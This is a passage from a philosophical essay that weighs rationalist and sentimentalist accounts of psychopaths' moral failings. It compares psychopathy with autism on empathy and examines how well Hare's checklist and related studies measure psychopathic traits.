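A defect in practical reasoning wouldn't by itself explain why psychopaths mistreat people. Many people gamble for too long, or give up one career plan for another without preparing for either, but most of them still care about their friends and feel guilty about hurting them. Rationalists therefore have to explain why poor reasoning makes psychopaths callous and not just unsuccessful.

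According to Wonderly, Kennett thinks psychopaths are rational only in the short term. A psychopath may plan to become a professional athlete and decide later the same day to become a doctor, with no training for either. For Kennett, a rational agent must also be able to ask whether a desire gives him a reason to act, and to control himself accordingly. She links these abilities to morality by pointing out that they emerge in children at around the same time as the ability to distinguish moral rules from conventions. This is thin evidence of a connection, because children also learn unrelated skills at about that age, such as pedaling a tricycle. In *Responsibility status of the psychopath* (2008), Paul Litton makes the stronger claim that anyone who can govern himself rationally can also understand moral considerations and act on them. But this is close to the point in dispute, so it needs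 an argument that doesn't assume that a rational person will take other people's interests into account.

Watson (2013), in *Psychopathic Agency and Prudential Deficits*, observes that psychopaths are supposed to be egocentric but seem as careless of themselves as of others. He hypothesizes that both kinds of carelessness have the same cause, which is that psychopaths can't step back from their own impulses and assess them. For example, a woman who feels like skipping work can ask whether she will regret it tomorrow, which is a question of prudence, or whether it would be fair to the colleague who has to cover for her, which is a question of morality. Either question requires her to assess her impulse. A person who couldn't do this would neglect both his own future and other people.

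Watson's hypothesis also helps separate psychopaths from ordinary imprudent people. A gambler who loses his rent money usually reproaches himself for breaking his own standards. According to Wonderly, Watson thinks that to value something is partly to have standards for criticizing and correcting oneself, and that psychopaths can't value things in this way. If he is right, counting psychopaths' bad decisions is less informative than finding out whether they regard those decisions as mistakes.

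But a common cause should produce failings of roughly similar severity. Wonderly asks why psychopaths' moral deficits seem so much worse than their general rational ones, and this is harder for Watson to answer because the average difference on the learning tasks is small. Psychopaths who plan well would be even harder to explain. Wonderly also mentions narcissists, who seem to value themselves but not other people. If that description is accurate, someone can have standards for his own life and still be indifferent to other people's lives.

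Watson assumes that the standard description of psychopaths is largely correct. But Hare's checklist includes impulsiveness, irresponsibility and a lack of realistic long-term goals, so researchers who use it to select psychopaths will find them imprudent partly because of how they were selected. To support Watson, researchers would have to show that callous people are imprudent even when they were not selected for imprudence. Whether they are depends on which psychopathic traits cause the imprudence.

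In 1977 the philosopher Antony Duff proposed a different link, arguing that moral competence requires a "participant understanding" of at least some values, moral or not. Someone with this understanding can discuss a value, criticize how people apply it and extend it to new cases. For example, a man who values friendship can work out what he owes a friend who has joined a cult, which he couldn't do if he had only learned that friends remember birthdays. Duff thought this understanding depends on emotional sensibilities and a practical commitment to the value, and that psychopaths lack it. His account fits Cleckley's patient, who took no interest in literature or other people's joys and couldn't see why anyone did. It also explains why an ordinary gambler isn't amoral, since he can bet too much and still understand friendship well.

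Duff's proposal is less helpful to rationalists than it appears. If understanding a value requires emotion, a sentimentalist can accept nearly everything he says about psychopaths. And if understanding also requires commitment, nobody can understand a value and be indifferent to it, so Duff has excluded the amoralist by definition. But researchers can test, without measuring motivation, whether psychopaths can extend a value to new cases. They could ask psychopaths what loyalty or honesty requires in unfamiliar situations, and compare their answers with those of other people of similar intelligence.

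### Can an emotional deficit be a rational one?

Coates's preferred defense of rationalism doesn't need a separate defect of reason. He claims that emotions are part of responding to reasons, and he bases this claim on the work of Damasio. Damasio's somatic marker hypothesis holds that past experience attaches bodily feelings to a person's options. In the Iowa task, a player who has lost money on deck A comes to feel uneasy about it, and this unease steers him toward a better deck.

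Patients with ventromedial damage often recognize the right strategy in the gambling task but continue to play badly. Damasio hypothesizes that this happens because the usual feelings don't guide their choices. If so, their problem has an emotional source, but failing to do what they know they have reason to do is also a standard example of practical irrationality. At least in these patients, the same deficit seems to be one of both emotion and practical reasoning.

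Other rationalists have made room for emotion too. Wonderly reports that Kennett cites Kant's view that people need moral feeling to be receptive to reason. Kennett suggests that psychopaths may lack the displeasure most people feel at their own inconsistencies. Maibom argues that learning from experience is part of reasoning, so if a child's weak negative emotions prevent him from learning from punishment, they affect his moral education through a rational capacity.

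Damasio's evidence concerns prudence, however. A player who wants money has a reason to avoid deck A, and both sides agree that ignoring that reason is irrational. They disagree about whether a victim's distress gives a psychopath a reason to stop when he doesn't care about her. Calling his weak response a failure of reason assumes that her distress does give him one. So Coates can answer the charge that psychopaths' emotional deficit refutes justificatory rationalism, but he can't use the deficit as evidence for the theory.

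If Coates is right, we can still ask how general psychopaths' deficit is, but it makes little sense to ask whether it is rational or emotional. If their feelings fail to guide their choices in general, the psychopaths who care least about their victims should tend to do worst at the card game, and rationalists could explain both failings in the same way. If their feelings fail mainly in response to other people's distress, indifference to victims and performance at the card game should be largely unrelated, and sentimentalists would have the simpler explanation. The average deficit on the learning tasks seems too small to account for a severe indifference to other people, which is some evidence for the narrower failure. A better test would give the same prisoners the card game and a measure of their response to distress, and check whether the results are correlated.

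## Can a person without empathy still be moved by moral reasons?

If psychopaths are indifferent to right and wrong because they lack empathy, other people who lack empathy should be indifferent too. Kennett (2002), in *Autism, empathy and moral agency*, argues that autistic people are a counterexample. Autism is a developmental condition that makes other people's thoughts and feelings hard to read and often goes with a strong attachment to routine. Kennett considers autistic people without severe intellectual or language impairments. Her argument runs as follows:

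1. Psychopaths lack empathy, and moral considerations don't move them.
2. Autistic people lack empathy too.
3. Moral considerations do move many autistic people, who are often conscientious.
4. So a lack of empathy is not what separates psychopaths from people who take morality seriously.
5. What separates them is a concern to act on reasons, which autistic people can have and psychopaths lack.

Kennett calls this concern "reverence for reason", an idea she takes from Kant. Suppose a cashier gives a woman ten dollars too much in change. She feels nothing for the cashier, and nobody would find out if she kept the money, but she returns it because it isn't hers. Kant would say she acts from duty. In *Caring and Empathy*, Driver (2010) quotes Kennett's claim that autistic people can realize that "other people's interests are reason-giving in the same way as one's own", even if they have trouble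 finding out what those interests are.

This account supports Kennett's 2006 reply to Nichols, who argued that psychopaths' reason is sound because their intelligence and perspective-taking are normal. A Kantian rationalist doesn't claim that high intelligence is enough for moral agency. A man may work out how to empty his aunt's bank account without treating her interests as a reason not to. If reverence for reason is itself a rational capacity, he is intelligent but lacks part of what reason requires, so he is not a counterexample to rationalism.

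### Knowing what others feel and being moved by it

Bollard (2013), in *Psychopathy, Autism and Questions of Moral Agency*, objects that the first two premises use "empathy" for different things. Cognitive empathy is the ability to work out what another person thinks or feels, for example that a friend is grieving. Affective empathy is an emotional response to that person's feelings or situation, such as sadness at the friend's grief. Kennett treats the emotion as the result of imagining oneself in the other person's place, so she expects anyone who can't imagine this to lack the emotion. Bollard thinks a person can have one without the other.

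Evidence on autism suggests that autistic people do respond emotionally to other people's feelings when they are aware of them. In a 1992 study by Sigman and colleagues, parents playing with their children pretended to hurt themselves with a toy hammer. Autistic children were less likely than other children to notice, but those who did notice reacted emotionally and comforted the parent as often as the other children did. In 2008, Dziobek and colleagues asked autistic adults what people in photographs were thinking or feeling. The autistic adults did worse than the comparison group, but once the researchers told them the right answers, their emotional reactions were about as strong as other people's.

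Older descriptions of autism missed this difference. The psychologist Uta Frith wrote in 1989 that autistic people were noted for "their indifference to other people's distress". But someone who hasn't noticed the distress can look as indifferent as someone who doesn't care about it. Bollard retells the case of Jerry, an autistic fourteen-year-old who disappeared during a family trip to a Mexican border town. His family searched all day and found that he had walked ten miles back to their hotel. It hadn't occurred to him that they would worry. Jim Sinclair, an autistic writer, describes the problem as "not understanding rather than not caring".

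The blanket claim that autistic people lack empathy is therefore wrong, at least about affective empathy. But these studies compare averages, and autistic people differ widely, so some may respond weakly even to distress they recognize. The error also matters outside the debate about psychopaths. *Do Neurotypicals Have Intact Moral Agency?* (2020), by an autistic author, disputes the argument that moral agents need empathy, that autistic people lack it, and that they are therefore not full moral agents. That argument shares Kennett's second premise but concludes the opposite about autistic people.

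Bollard thinks psychopaths have the reverse pattern, with normal cognitive empathy and little affective empathy. As evidence that their cognitive empathy is normal, she cites a 1996 study in which 25 psychopaths understood characters' mental states in stories as well as 25 other people did. A study that small could easily miss any difference that wasn't large. *Psychopathic traits and theory of mind task performance* (Song, Jones and colleagues, 2023) combined 42 studies with 7,463 participants and found that people with more psychopathic traits were worse at working out what others think, intend or feel. This result didn't clearly vary with age, being in custody, or whether the test was about thoughts or emotions. The impairment was greater for the interpersonal and affective traits than for the impulsive and antisocial ones.

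Psychopaths probably don't read other people quite as well as their reputation for manipulation suggests, and Nichols was too quick to call their perspective-taking normal. But they can score somewhat lower on average and still read a victim well enough to deceive her. Poor cognitive empathy can't be the main reason psychopaths mistreat people, since autistic people have trouble with it too and many of them are conscientious. The two groups differ most clearly in how they respond to another person's distress once they know about it. Psychopaths seem to respond weakly, though the evidence is better for some measures than for others.

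This undermines Kennett's fourth step. If autistic people usually have affective empathy, sentimentalists can say that this empathy makes them conscientious and that psychopaths are amoral because they lack it.

### Can people make up for missing empathy?

Kennett's conclusion would be too strong even if psychopaths and autistic people both lacked empathy entirely. *Psychopathy, Mindreading, and Moral Responsibility* (2010) quotes her saying that some autistic people seem "capable of compensating for this deficit". Psychopaths might be amoral because they lack both empathy and whatever these autistic people use in its place. In that case, autistic people could show that empathy isn't necessary for being moral, but a lack of empathy would still be part of why psychopaths are amoral.

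To show that affective empathy isn't necessary, Kennett needs only examples of people, autistic or not, who reliably treat others well for moral reasons but feel little even when they clearly recognize someone's distress. Researchers could look for them by telling participants what another person feels, as Dziobek and colleagues did, measuring how strongly the participants respond, and checking whether those who respond least are less conscientious. If they are just as conscientious, Kennett is right that concern for others need not depend on affective empathy.

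### What moved Sinclair?

Kennett's evidence for reverence for reason comes mostly from what autistic people have written about themselves. Sinclair describes meeting a man who was sobbing too hard to answer questions about what would help. Sinclair could tell that he was upset and that some action "would be better than nothing", but didn't know which. Kennett thinks Sinclair treated the man's distress as a reason to act and was trying to do the right thing, whatever that might be.

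Bollard points out that Sinclair may have had other motives. One is a wish to do what people usually do when someone cries, since many autistic people want to pass for normal. Driver discusses a reply to Kennett by the philosopher Michael Slote, who also thinks that some of Kennett's examples show a desire to fit in or please others. Another possible motive is sympathy stirred by the man's tears. Any of these motives could lead someone to put a hand on the man's shoulder, but they would lead to different actions if the circumstances changed.

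| Motive | If most people want to be touched but this man hates it | If Sinclair feels no sympathy |
|---|---|---|
| To do what is right | Looks for another way to help | Still tries to help |
| To do what people usually do | Touches him anyway | Still touches him |
| To comfort the man out of sympathy | Looks for another way to help | May do nothing |

Sinclair asked the man how to help, which is some evidence that he wasn't acting only from a desire to fit in. If he had only wanted to seem normal, he would have had more reason to copy what others do. But the story doesn't show whether he acted from duty or sympathy. Bollard thinks the man's distress moved Sinclair, although the passage she quotes mentions only that he recognized it.

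Kennett also cites Temple Grandin, an autistic woman whom the neurologist Oliver Sacks described in *An Anthropologist on Mars*. Grandin built up a mental library of "videotapes" of how people had behaved in various situations and replayed them to predict what others would do. Her method shows that someone can learn about other people by inference when imagination doesn't help, but a swindler could use the same method, so it doesn't explain why she wanted to learn. Sacks also reports that Grandin reacted at once to violence and pain, and that a story about a young man who had gouged out his own eyes affected her deeply. She is therefore a poor example of someone who is moral without affective empathy.

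Critics also suspect that conscientious autistic people follow moral rules because they like rules. In the master's thesis *Modern sentimentalism is generally ‘Kantian rationalism in sentimentalist clothes’*, Scholten van Aschat (2025) reports Kennett's answer that autistic people are willing to change their principles when they learn how those principles affect others. Such willingness would suggest that they care about the people the rules protect, because someone who loved rules for their own sake would resist an exception to "always tell the truth" even after learning that a blunt answer had humiliated a friend. But we'd also expect sympathy to make someone willing to accept the exception.

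A person might also want to do right without seeing what makes an act right. Some theories judge people by whether they respond to the particular considerations that make an act right, such as this man's grief. *Moral Appraisal for Everyone* (2021) argues that these theories have trouble accommodating some neuroatypical people, and proposes asking instead whether someone responds to the reasons we can reasonably expect her to respond to. By that standard, Sinclair's attempt to help could deserve full credit even if Sinclair didn't understand why touch comforts people.

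### Is concern for reasons a passion?

Sentimentalists can also accept that some people are moral without much empathy but deny that reason moves them. McGeer (2008) takes this approach in *Varieties of moral agency*. According to Driver, McGeer thinks that autistic people's concern with rules comes from a strong desire for order. McGeer distinguishes three kinds of concern that can support morality: compassion for others, concern about one's place in society, and concern about a larger, "cosmic" order. Psychopaths seem to lack all three. On this view, an autistic woman who can't stand unfair treatment may be moved by feeling as much as a man who weeps at other people's misfortunes is.

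A desire for order isn't enough to make someone moral, because a prison guard who loves order may consistently enforce cruel rules. Something must also make the autistic woman care whether the order is fair. Scholten van Aschat reports Maibom's objection that McGeer assigns this role to reason. If people use reason to decide which ends are worth pursuing, and an act is moral because of the end they choose, McGeer's theory looks like Kennett's. McGeer could answer that people identify the end through reason but pursue it only because of a passion. She could also say that compassion distinguishes the woman from the guard, but then autistic people would need the emotional response to others that they were supposed to be moral without.

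In *Affective empathy as core moral agency*, Aaltola (2014) argues that affective empathy is the baseline of moral agency and that other capacities build on it. *Empatian lajeista ja niiden moraalisesta*, a Finnish review of her later book, describes the model as a set of rings, with affective empathy at the center, reason and the other forms of empathy in the next ring, and reflective empathy, which brings them all together, on the outside. Aaltola can therefore accept that people need reason when empathy fails them, for example when a judge pities the defendant in front of her and has to remember the absent victim.

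Aaltola and Kennett disagree partly about what "reason" means. Aaltola defines rationality as neutral, logical analysis that aims at the best choice and is detached from emotion. Psychopaths can do this, so she concludes that they don't lack rationality. But by this definition, the reverence for reason that Kennett describes isn't purely rational, because it includes being moved. Aaltola and Kennett could therefore agree on every fact about a psychopath and still disagree about whether his reason is defective.

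They do disagree about what a moral person needs, and Driver gives a reason to doubt that it has to be shared feeling. A doctor deciding which casualties to treat first must damp her emotional responses, because she couldn't work if she felt what each patient feels. She still cares whether they live. Aaltola could reply that the doctor wouldn't care if she had never felt for anyone. If so, people would need affective empathy to become moral. The doctor isn't a counterexample to that claim, but a conscientious person who had never had affective empathy would be.

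Driver herself thinks that sentimentalism requires caring, not empathy. She thinks caring about doing the right thing is enough, even in a person with no close relationships. She also thinks moral agents must be able to assess their own feelings, as when a teacher notices that she likes one student too much to grade him fairly. Autistic people can do both, so Driver counts them as moral agents. Kennett would accept nearly all of this, but Driver says the commitment to doing the right thing is based on a desire, whereas Kennett says it is based on a rational capacity.

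### Reason or desire?

Kennett has an answer to Driver. According to Scholten van Aschat, Kennett's *Reasons, Reverence, and Value* (2008) describes reverence for reason as a disposition, not a feeling of awe or respect. A woman who loves chess doesn't think that people who dislike it are making a mistake. But if she returns extra change out of reverence for reason, she thinks that anyone in her place would have reason to return it, whatever they wanted. She thinks differently in the two cases, but that doesn't settle where her motivation comes from. People can have strong desires about how everyone should behave, and may experience those desires as demands of reason.

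It would help to know how general the concern is. A concern for reasons as such should extend to reasons of every kind, including evidence against a favorite belief and the interests of one's future self, so a person who lacked it should be careless about all of them. *Responsibility status of the psychopath* makes a similar prediction, that anyone who can't grasp moral reasons will have wider rational deficits. Psychopaths' average deficit on the learning tasks is small, so those tasks give the prediction only limited support.

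Bollard agrees with Kennett that moral agents need reverence for the moral law, but thinks that affective empathy helps them see when it applies. Kant held that people have an indirect duty to cultivate compassion, and should visit sickrooms and debtors' prisons instead of avoiding them. The philosopher Barbara Herman adds that people can't apply Kant's test unless they already see that a situation calls for moral judgment. For example, a man won't ask whether he may ignore a cry for help if he takes it for background noise. Bollard concludes that psychopaths lack a source of moral understanding because they lack affective empathy.

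Bollard's proposal fits awkwardly with her claim that psychopaths know perfectly well what their victims feel. A man who knows that a woman is terrified already has the information that affective empathy would give him. He seems to lack any tendency to treat her terror as a reason to stop. Bollard could say that affective empathy would make the woman's terror stand out to him as important, but then it would do more than inform him. According to Scholten van Aschat, Kennett already grants that empathy provides useful information about other people's interests. So Bollard's proposal differs from Kennett's only if affective empathy also helps turn that information into a reason.

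### Could any psychopath refute Kennett?

Kennett's account risks being true by definition. If the only sign that a person lacks reverence for reason is that morality doesn't move them, every psychopath will seem to confirm the account. Roskies made the same complaint about conditional internalism.

In later work that Scholten van Aschat describes, Kennett proposes two other signs. The first is discomfort at one's own inconsistencies, which she thinks psychopaths lack and autistic people feel especially strongly. But a psychopath who lies calmly may have no principle against lying, in which case he isn't being inconsistent. Researchers would have to test him on standards he does hold. For example, they could find a man who despises cheating at cards and show him that he had miscounted the score in his own favor. If psychopaths are untroubled even by breaking their own standards, Kennett is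 right that they lack something more general than concern for others. If breaking them bothers psychopaths as much as it bothers other people, but a victim's suffering doesn't, she has misidentified what they lack.

The second sign is what the philosopher Karen Jones calls moral conversability, the ability to use moral concepts with an understanding of the reasons behind them. Wonderly gives the example of a psychopath who seemed to lack it. Just after describing how he had raped and killed a woman, he advised his interviewer to practice "caring, communication and compassion" in relationships. He may not have understood what caring and compassion require, or he may have understood and been trying to charm the interviewer.

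The MIT OpenCourseWare lecture notes *Autism and Sociopathy* contrast two explanations of how psychopaths differ from autistic people. The first is that both groups understand morality equally well but differ in motivation. The second is that both have the same empathic responses, but only autistic people understand the difference between moral and conventional rules. The second is hard to maintain, because the groups' empathic responses do seem to differ and the evidence that psychopaths can't make the distinction is weak. Kennett's appeal to conversability requires a subtler failure of understanding. Researchers could test her proposal, like Duff's, by asking psychopaths to extend a value to new cases. They could also ask them to explain why a familiar rule has the exceptions it has. Good answers from people who remain unmoved would be evidence against her proposal.

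She could still reply that anyone who doesn't treat other people's interests as reasons is irrational, however well he does on such tests. But that is justificatory rationalism, which needs a philosophical argument and isn't supported by comparing psychopaths with autistic people. A rationalist influenced by Aristotle and the philosopher Philippa Foot might argue that human moral reasoning depends on empathy, benevolence and reluctance to cause harm. A psychopath who lacked these could be good at every other kind of reasoning and still be defective in this one. Sentimentalists would accept most of that description and object only to calling the missing capacities rational. And someone who felt no empathy but was still conscientious would be as much of a problem for this kind of rationalism as for Aaltola's sentimentalism.

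## Is psychopathy one condition, and how well is it measured?

Kennett, Bollard and Aaltola disagree about what psychopaths lack, but all three assume that every psychopath lacks the same thing. If people who score high on Hare's checklist (PCL-R) differ from one another in empathy and remorse, findings about them may not apply to people who lack empathy or remorse.

### What a score of 30 leaves open

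*Psychopathy: Philosophical and Empirical Challenges* (Jurjako, Malatesti and McMillan, 2018) lists the checklist's 20 items by facet. Each item is worth up to 2 points. The last column of the table gives the highest total someone could reach while scoring zero on every item in that row.

| Facet | Items | Points | Highest total without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpersonal | Glib charm, grandiosity, pathological lying, manipulation | 8 | 32 |
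| Affective | Lack of remorse, shallow feelings, callousness or lack of empathy, failure to accept responsibility | 8 | 32 |
| Lifestyle | Need for stimulation, living off others, lack of realistic long-term goals, impulsivity, irresponsibility | 10 | 30 |
| Antisocial | Poor behavioral controls, early behavior problems, juvenile delinquency, revoked parole or other conditional release, varied crimes | 10 | 30 |
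| None | Promiscuity, many short marriages | 4 | 36 |

Two men can each reach 30 by scoring 2 on 15 items and 0 on the other five. If they have no zeros on the same item, they share only ten of the 20 traits. About 14 million combinations of item scores add up to 30 or more.

The argument from psychopaths to sentimentalism depends on four affective traits: lack of remorse, lack of empathy, shallow feelings, and failure to accept responsibility. The items for these traits are worth 8 points, so a man who scored zero on all four could still score up to 32 and count as a psychopath, since the cutoff is 30. Such a man would be very rare, because only 153 of the possible combinations of scores on the other items add up to 30 or more, and the affective items tend to go together with the rest. But a man who scored 1 on each affective item, meaning that it partly applied, could lose six points elsewhere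 and still reach 30. With a cutoff of 25, which many European countries use, he could lose 11.

The checklist gives more weight to imprudence than to coldness. Someone who scores zero on the five lifestyle items, which include impulsivity, irresponsibility, lack of realistic goals and living off other people, can reach the usual cutoff of 30 only with the maximum score on every other item. If he also controls his temper, he scores zero on behavioral controls and can't get above 28, however little he cares about other people.

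### Do high scorers lack empathy?

A 2025 review by Larsen and three colleagues covered 66 studies of empathy in 5,711 people assessed with one of Hare's checklists. The studies used questionnaires and other empathy tests, or asked people to recognize emotions in faces and videos. Of the 1,672 results they reported, 89 percent were not statistically significant. The studies with more statistical power had a higher share of null results (89 percent) than those with less (81 percent). If small samples were hiding a real deficit, we would expect the reverse. Larsen and his colleagues concluded that there is little evidence that people with high checklist scores lack empathy.

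*When Does a Man Become a Monster?*, Palo Alto University's summary of the review, points out a gap between clinicians' ratings and test results. Most of the people studied had high scores partly because a clinician thought they lacked empathy, yet they did about as well as others on empathy tests. Clinicians also find remorse and empathy hard to score reliably. They may be inferring a lack of feeling from a man's crimes, in which case his score can't help explain why he committed them.

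Counting null results is a crude method that can't estimate how large a deficit might be. If there were no true differences, about 5 percent of results should be significant by chance, but 11 percent were. The reviewers suspect that flexible analysis accounts for the significant results, though some could be real. They decided against a meta-analysis because too many studies left out the necessary statistics. Song and colleagues did combine results and found a deficit in cognitive empathy, but many of their participants were not in prison.

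The review also omits the evidence that matters most to Blair, which is how strongly psychopaths' bodies react to another person's distress. In 2018, Maibom accepted that this reaction is usually weak, but she took the reaction to be a sign of stress or fear, so a man with a weak reaction could still feel some concern. She also described an experiment by Harma Meffert and colleagues, who showed psychopaths a hand being slapped. When the researchers told them to feel with the person, activity in brain areas related to empathy was close to normal. These men may be able to empathize but seldom do so unprompted.

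### Primary and secondary psychopaths

The distinction between primary and secondary psychopaths goes back to the psychiatrist Benjamin Karpman, who argued in the 1940s that some people who behave like psychopaths have a different condition. *An investigation of the relationship between psychopathy and greater gray matter density* describes primary psychopaths as callous, charming and low in anxiety. They usually use aggression to get something they want, and their executive functioning, which includes planning and self-control, is often normal or better. Secondary psychopaths are more impulsive and tend to be violent when provoked.

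Nichols's argument depends on primary psychopaths, since he describes people who reason well and feel little. But Maibom cited evidence that secondary psychopaths are more violent. Angry and anxious people, rather than cold ones, may therefore often commit the crimes that make psychopaths seem alien.

The two groups may also have had different childhoods. *The Emotionally Sensitive Child-Adverse Parenting Experiences-Allostatic (Over)Load (ESCAPE-AL) Model* traces secondary psychopathic traits to adverse parenting of emotionally sensitive children. If this is right, a secondary psychopath may have been upset at the age of four by his sister's crying and become callous later. On Blair's theory, children learn from such experiences that hurting people is wrong, so his adult judgments would not test whether someone can learn this without feeling.

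Researchers don't agree on how to separate primary from secondary psychopathy. Some treat high scores on the interpersonal and affective factor as a sign of primary psychopathy and high scores on the other factor as a sign of secondary psychopathy. *A Latent Profile Analysis of Violent Offenders Based on PCL-R Factor Scores* calls this simplistic, because a study of offenders with extreme scores found a primary group that was also very high on the antisocial facet. *Psychopathy Subgroups* reports little agreement about the nature of the subtypes and says that differences in method between studies limit how far the results generalize. Koenigs and colleagues divided their psychopaths by anxiety when they compared answers to sacrificial dilemmas, and a team that divided similar men differently could get a different result.

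### Traits that pull in opposite directions

Even without distinct types, the traits of psychopathy can have different effects. Callous traits were associated with worse performance on Aharoni and colleagues' forced-choice task but better performance in ranking crimes. The traits also relate differently to physical reactions. Most people startle more at a sudden noise while looking at something unpleasant. *Emotional Modulation of the Pupil Response in Psychopathy* cites a study that linked the absence of this increase to the interpersonal and affective factor but not to the impulsive and antisocial one.

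A total score can hide such differences. Suppose callous traits correlate .20 with errors on some task, and impulsive traits don't correlate with errors at all. The two factors correlate with each other at about .5, so if they contribute equally to the total, its correlation with errors will be .20/√(1 + 1 + 2 × .5), or about .12. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a correlation, a researcher would need roughly 190 prisoners when using the score for callous traits but nearly 600 when using the total. If impulsive traits instead correlated −.20 with errors, the total would show no relationship however many prisoners took part. *Personality disorders and violence* quotes the psychologist Scott Lilienfeld and his colleagues, who think that relying on total checklist scores "is no longer defensible".

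Questionnaires add to the measurement problem, because scales with similar names can measure different things. Jurjako, Malatesti and McMillan describe a 2015 study by Baskin-Sommers and colleagues, who gave the same prisoners the checklist, a questionnaire and tests of executive function. Scores on the questionnaire's fearless dominance scale and scores for the checklist's interpersonal and affective traits correlated with test performance in opposite directions, although many researchers regard the scale as a measure of those traits.

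One of the eight scales in the Psychopathic Personality Inventory, Coldheartedness, belongs to neither of its two factors, so a study that reports only the factors leaves out the scale closest to what sentimentalists are interested in. Differences in what psychopathy questionnaires measure may explain why Marshall and colleagues' results for utilitarian answers depended so much on the questionnaire used.

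### Prison, drugs and small samples

Most studies of diagnosed psychopaths take place in prisons or secure hospitals. *The Empathic Brain of Psychopaths* notes that the checklist is less suited to other settings because several of its items refer directly to crime. Gillespie, Jones and Garofalo, in *Psychopathy and dangerousness*, cite Hare's estimates that psychopaths make up 1 percent of the population and 25 percent of prisoners. If those figures hold for the United States, where fewer than 1 percent of adults are behind bars, fewer than a quarter of its psychopaths are in custody. *Are psychopaths insane* (Jefferson and Sifferd, 2019) reports that psychopaths who avoid the courts differ in some ways from those who don't.

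Prison samples are especially unsuitable for testing whether psychopaths reason badly about what to do. A man who acts on impulse and ignores the risk of punishment is more likely to be caught, and the same imprudence raises his score on the checklist. He has therefore been selected for imprudence twice before he plays Newman's card game. If he plays too long, this may reveal nothing about how callousness affects reasoning.

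Smith and Lilienfeld found that difficulty in shifting attention correlated with both main dimensions of psychopathy. This is weaker evidence than it seems that impulsivity isn't the whole explanation, because callous people also tend to be impulsive. If impulsive traits alone caused errors and correlated with them at .20, callous traits would still correlate with errors at about .10. Researchers could avoid this problem by comparing prisoners who are equally impulsive but differ in callousness.

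Drugs and alcohol are another confound. Sackris describes a 2021 meta-analysis in which De Brito and colleagues combined seven brain-imaging studies and found that psychopaths had less gray matter in two regions at the front of the brain. The psychopaths in all seven studies had a history of substance use disorder, which De Brito and colleagues accept might account for some of the difference. Years of heavy drinking could also make a prisoner worse at learning which decks of cards lose money. In *Psychopathy and medial frontal cortex*, Deming, Griffiths and colleagues (2024) reviewed MRI research on a region at the front of the brain and found mostly null results.

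Sackris blames many of the conflicting results on small samples, but poor sorting of subjects may also contribute. He quotes Jalava and two co-authors, who suggest that the checklist may produce a group "united by nothing more than their moral transgressions".

### Do psychopaths lie to researchers?

Psychologists have long suspected that psychopaths lie on questionnaires. In *The Relation Between Self-Reported Psychopathic Traits and Distorted Response Styles*, Ray, Hall and colleagues combined 45 studies to test this. They used scales that detect two kinds of distortion. People who claim many virtues that hardly anyone has are probably "faking good". Those who report many bizarre symptoms that real patients rarely have may be "faking bad", or may not be reading the questions.

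| | Total psychopathy score | Impulsive and antisocial traits |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with faking good | −.11 | −.16 |
| Correlation with faking bad | .27 | .32 |

People with more psychopathic traits were slightly less likely to claim unlikely virtues. Ray and colleagues say this should ease the worry that psychopaths make themselves look good on questionnaires. They also cite a 2011 study in which people's ratings of their own psychopathic traits agreed considerably with ratings by people who knew them.

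However, a man who hides his callousness will score low on psychopathy and high on unlikely virtues. Successful liars would therefore contribute to a negative correlation between the two scores, and researchers would find them among the low scorers on psychopathy. The studies also provide little evidence of how prisoners answer when they think their answers could affect their release.

The correlation with faking bad is a bigger problem for research on moral judgment. Someone who answers at random will agree with about half the statements that most people reject, which raises both the faking-bad score and the psychopathy score. This adds to the suspicion that careless answers explain part of the link between psychopathic traits and low sensitivity to norms in the CNI studies.

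Checklist raters can compare what a prisoner tells them with his file. Lies about convictions are much easier to catch this way than false claims of remorse, because files record offenses better than feelings.

### The critics

According to The Marshall Project (2025), Cleckley was frustrated until his death in 1984 that most researchers either rejected his idea of psychopathy or couldn't agree on how to define it. Newer critics of the diagnosis have more data, and some also criticize philosophers.

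In *Philosophers on Psychopaths*, Jalava and Griffiths (2017) argue that several philosophers have systematically misinterpreted or simplified the research to support the conclusion that psychopaths are too impaired to be morally responsible, perhaps because social scientists had done so first.

The debate about rationalism has the same weakness. Nichols, Prinz and Kumar all relied on Blair's very small 1995 study. Nichols had an excuse, because there was little other evidence about adults when he wrote in 2002, but Kumar wrote four years after Aharoni and colleagues published their much larger study. Critics can be careless too, as Sackris was with his list of failed replications.

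A 2020 systematic review by Larsen, Jalava and Griffiths found diagnosed psychopaths "equally capable" of making moral judgments. The review is a strong reason to reject the claim that psychopaths in general can't make such judgments, but a weaker reason to think that they judge just as other people do, because many of the studies were too small to detect a modest difference. Its conclusion is also compatible with Gawronski and Ng's results, since a person can be capable of making moral judgments and still give some norms less weight.

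In *Psychopathy Unmasked*, Larsen (2025) criticizes the science of psychopathy and its use in court, and argues that the diagnosis should no longer influence legal outcomes. The University of Chicago's podcast about the book lists the popular assumptions at issue: that psychopaths are more dangerous than other people, that nobody can treat them, and that their disorder is biological.

Larsen could be right about the courts without undermining all of the research. A judge has to decide what to do with one defendant, so relying on a weak average tendency may be useless or unfair. A sentimentalist can learn something from a weak tendency if it appears in the right trait. But she can't infer that trait from the diagnosis alone, and the review of empathy studies suggests that many philosophers have made that inference.

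### The defense

Defenders of the diagnosis reply that psychopathy scores predict behavior, which meaningless scores would not do. Gillespie and colleagues combined 17 results from ten earlier meta-analyses, covering about 77,000 people. Psychopathy correlated .284 with measures of dangerousness, which included reoffending, violence in institutions and aggression in laboratory tests. If both follow a bell curve, about 59 percent of people with above-average psychopathy scores are more dangerous than average, compared with 41 percent of those with below-average scores. This is a respectable effect for psychology, though the results varied widely between studies.

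The correlation was higher for questionnaires (.335) than for clinical ratings such as the checklist (.210). Part of the difference may arise because people often reported both their own traits and their own aggression, and someone willing to admit to one may be more willing to admit to the other. Clinical ratings have a similar weakness, since raters may take a man's psychopathy score and his record of violence from the same file. Past crimes also add to his score, and they predict future crimes whatever a person feels.

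Whether courts should use these scores remains disputed. In 2020, a group of experts warned against using the checklist to predict prison violence in death-penalty cases. Palo Alto University's *What not to use in assessing risk for institutional violence* puts the checklist's correlation with physical violence in institutions at only .17. Olver and colleagues (2020) defended the checklist against these experts in *Reliability and Validity of the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised in the Assessment of Risk*. Gillespie and colleagues report that Olver's group thinks the checklist does about as well as other tools.

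Prediction is the wrong test for the philosophical argument because it doesn't show which trait is responsible. Psychopathy scores could predict violence in some men because they are callous and in others because they are reckless, just as a credit score can predict default without showing whether a borrower lost his job or gambles. Gillespie and colleagues had planned to compare the separate traits but couldn't, because earlier reviews reported those traits too inconsistently.

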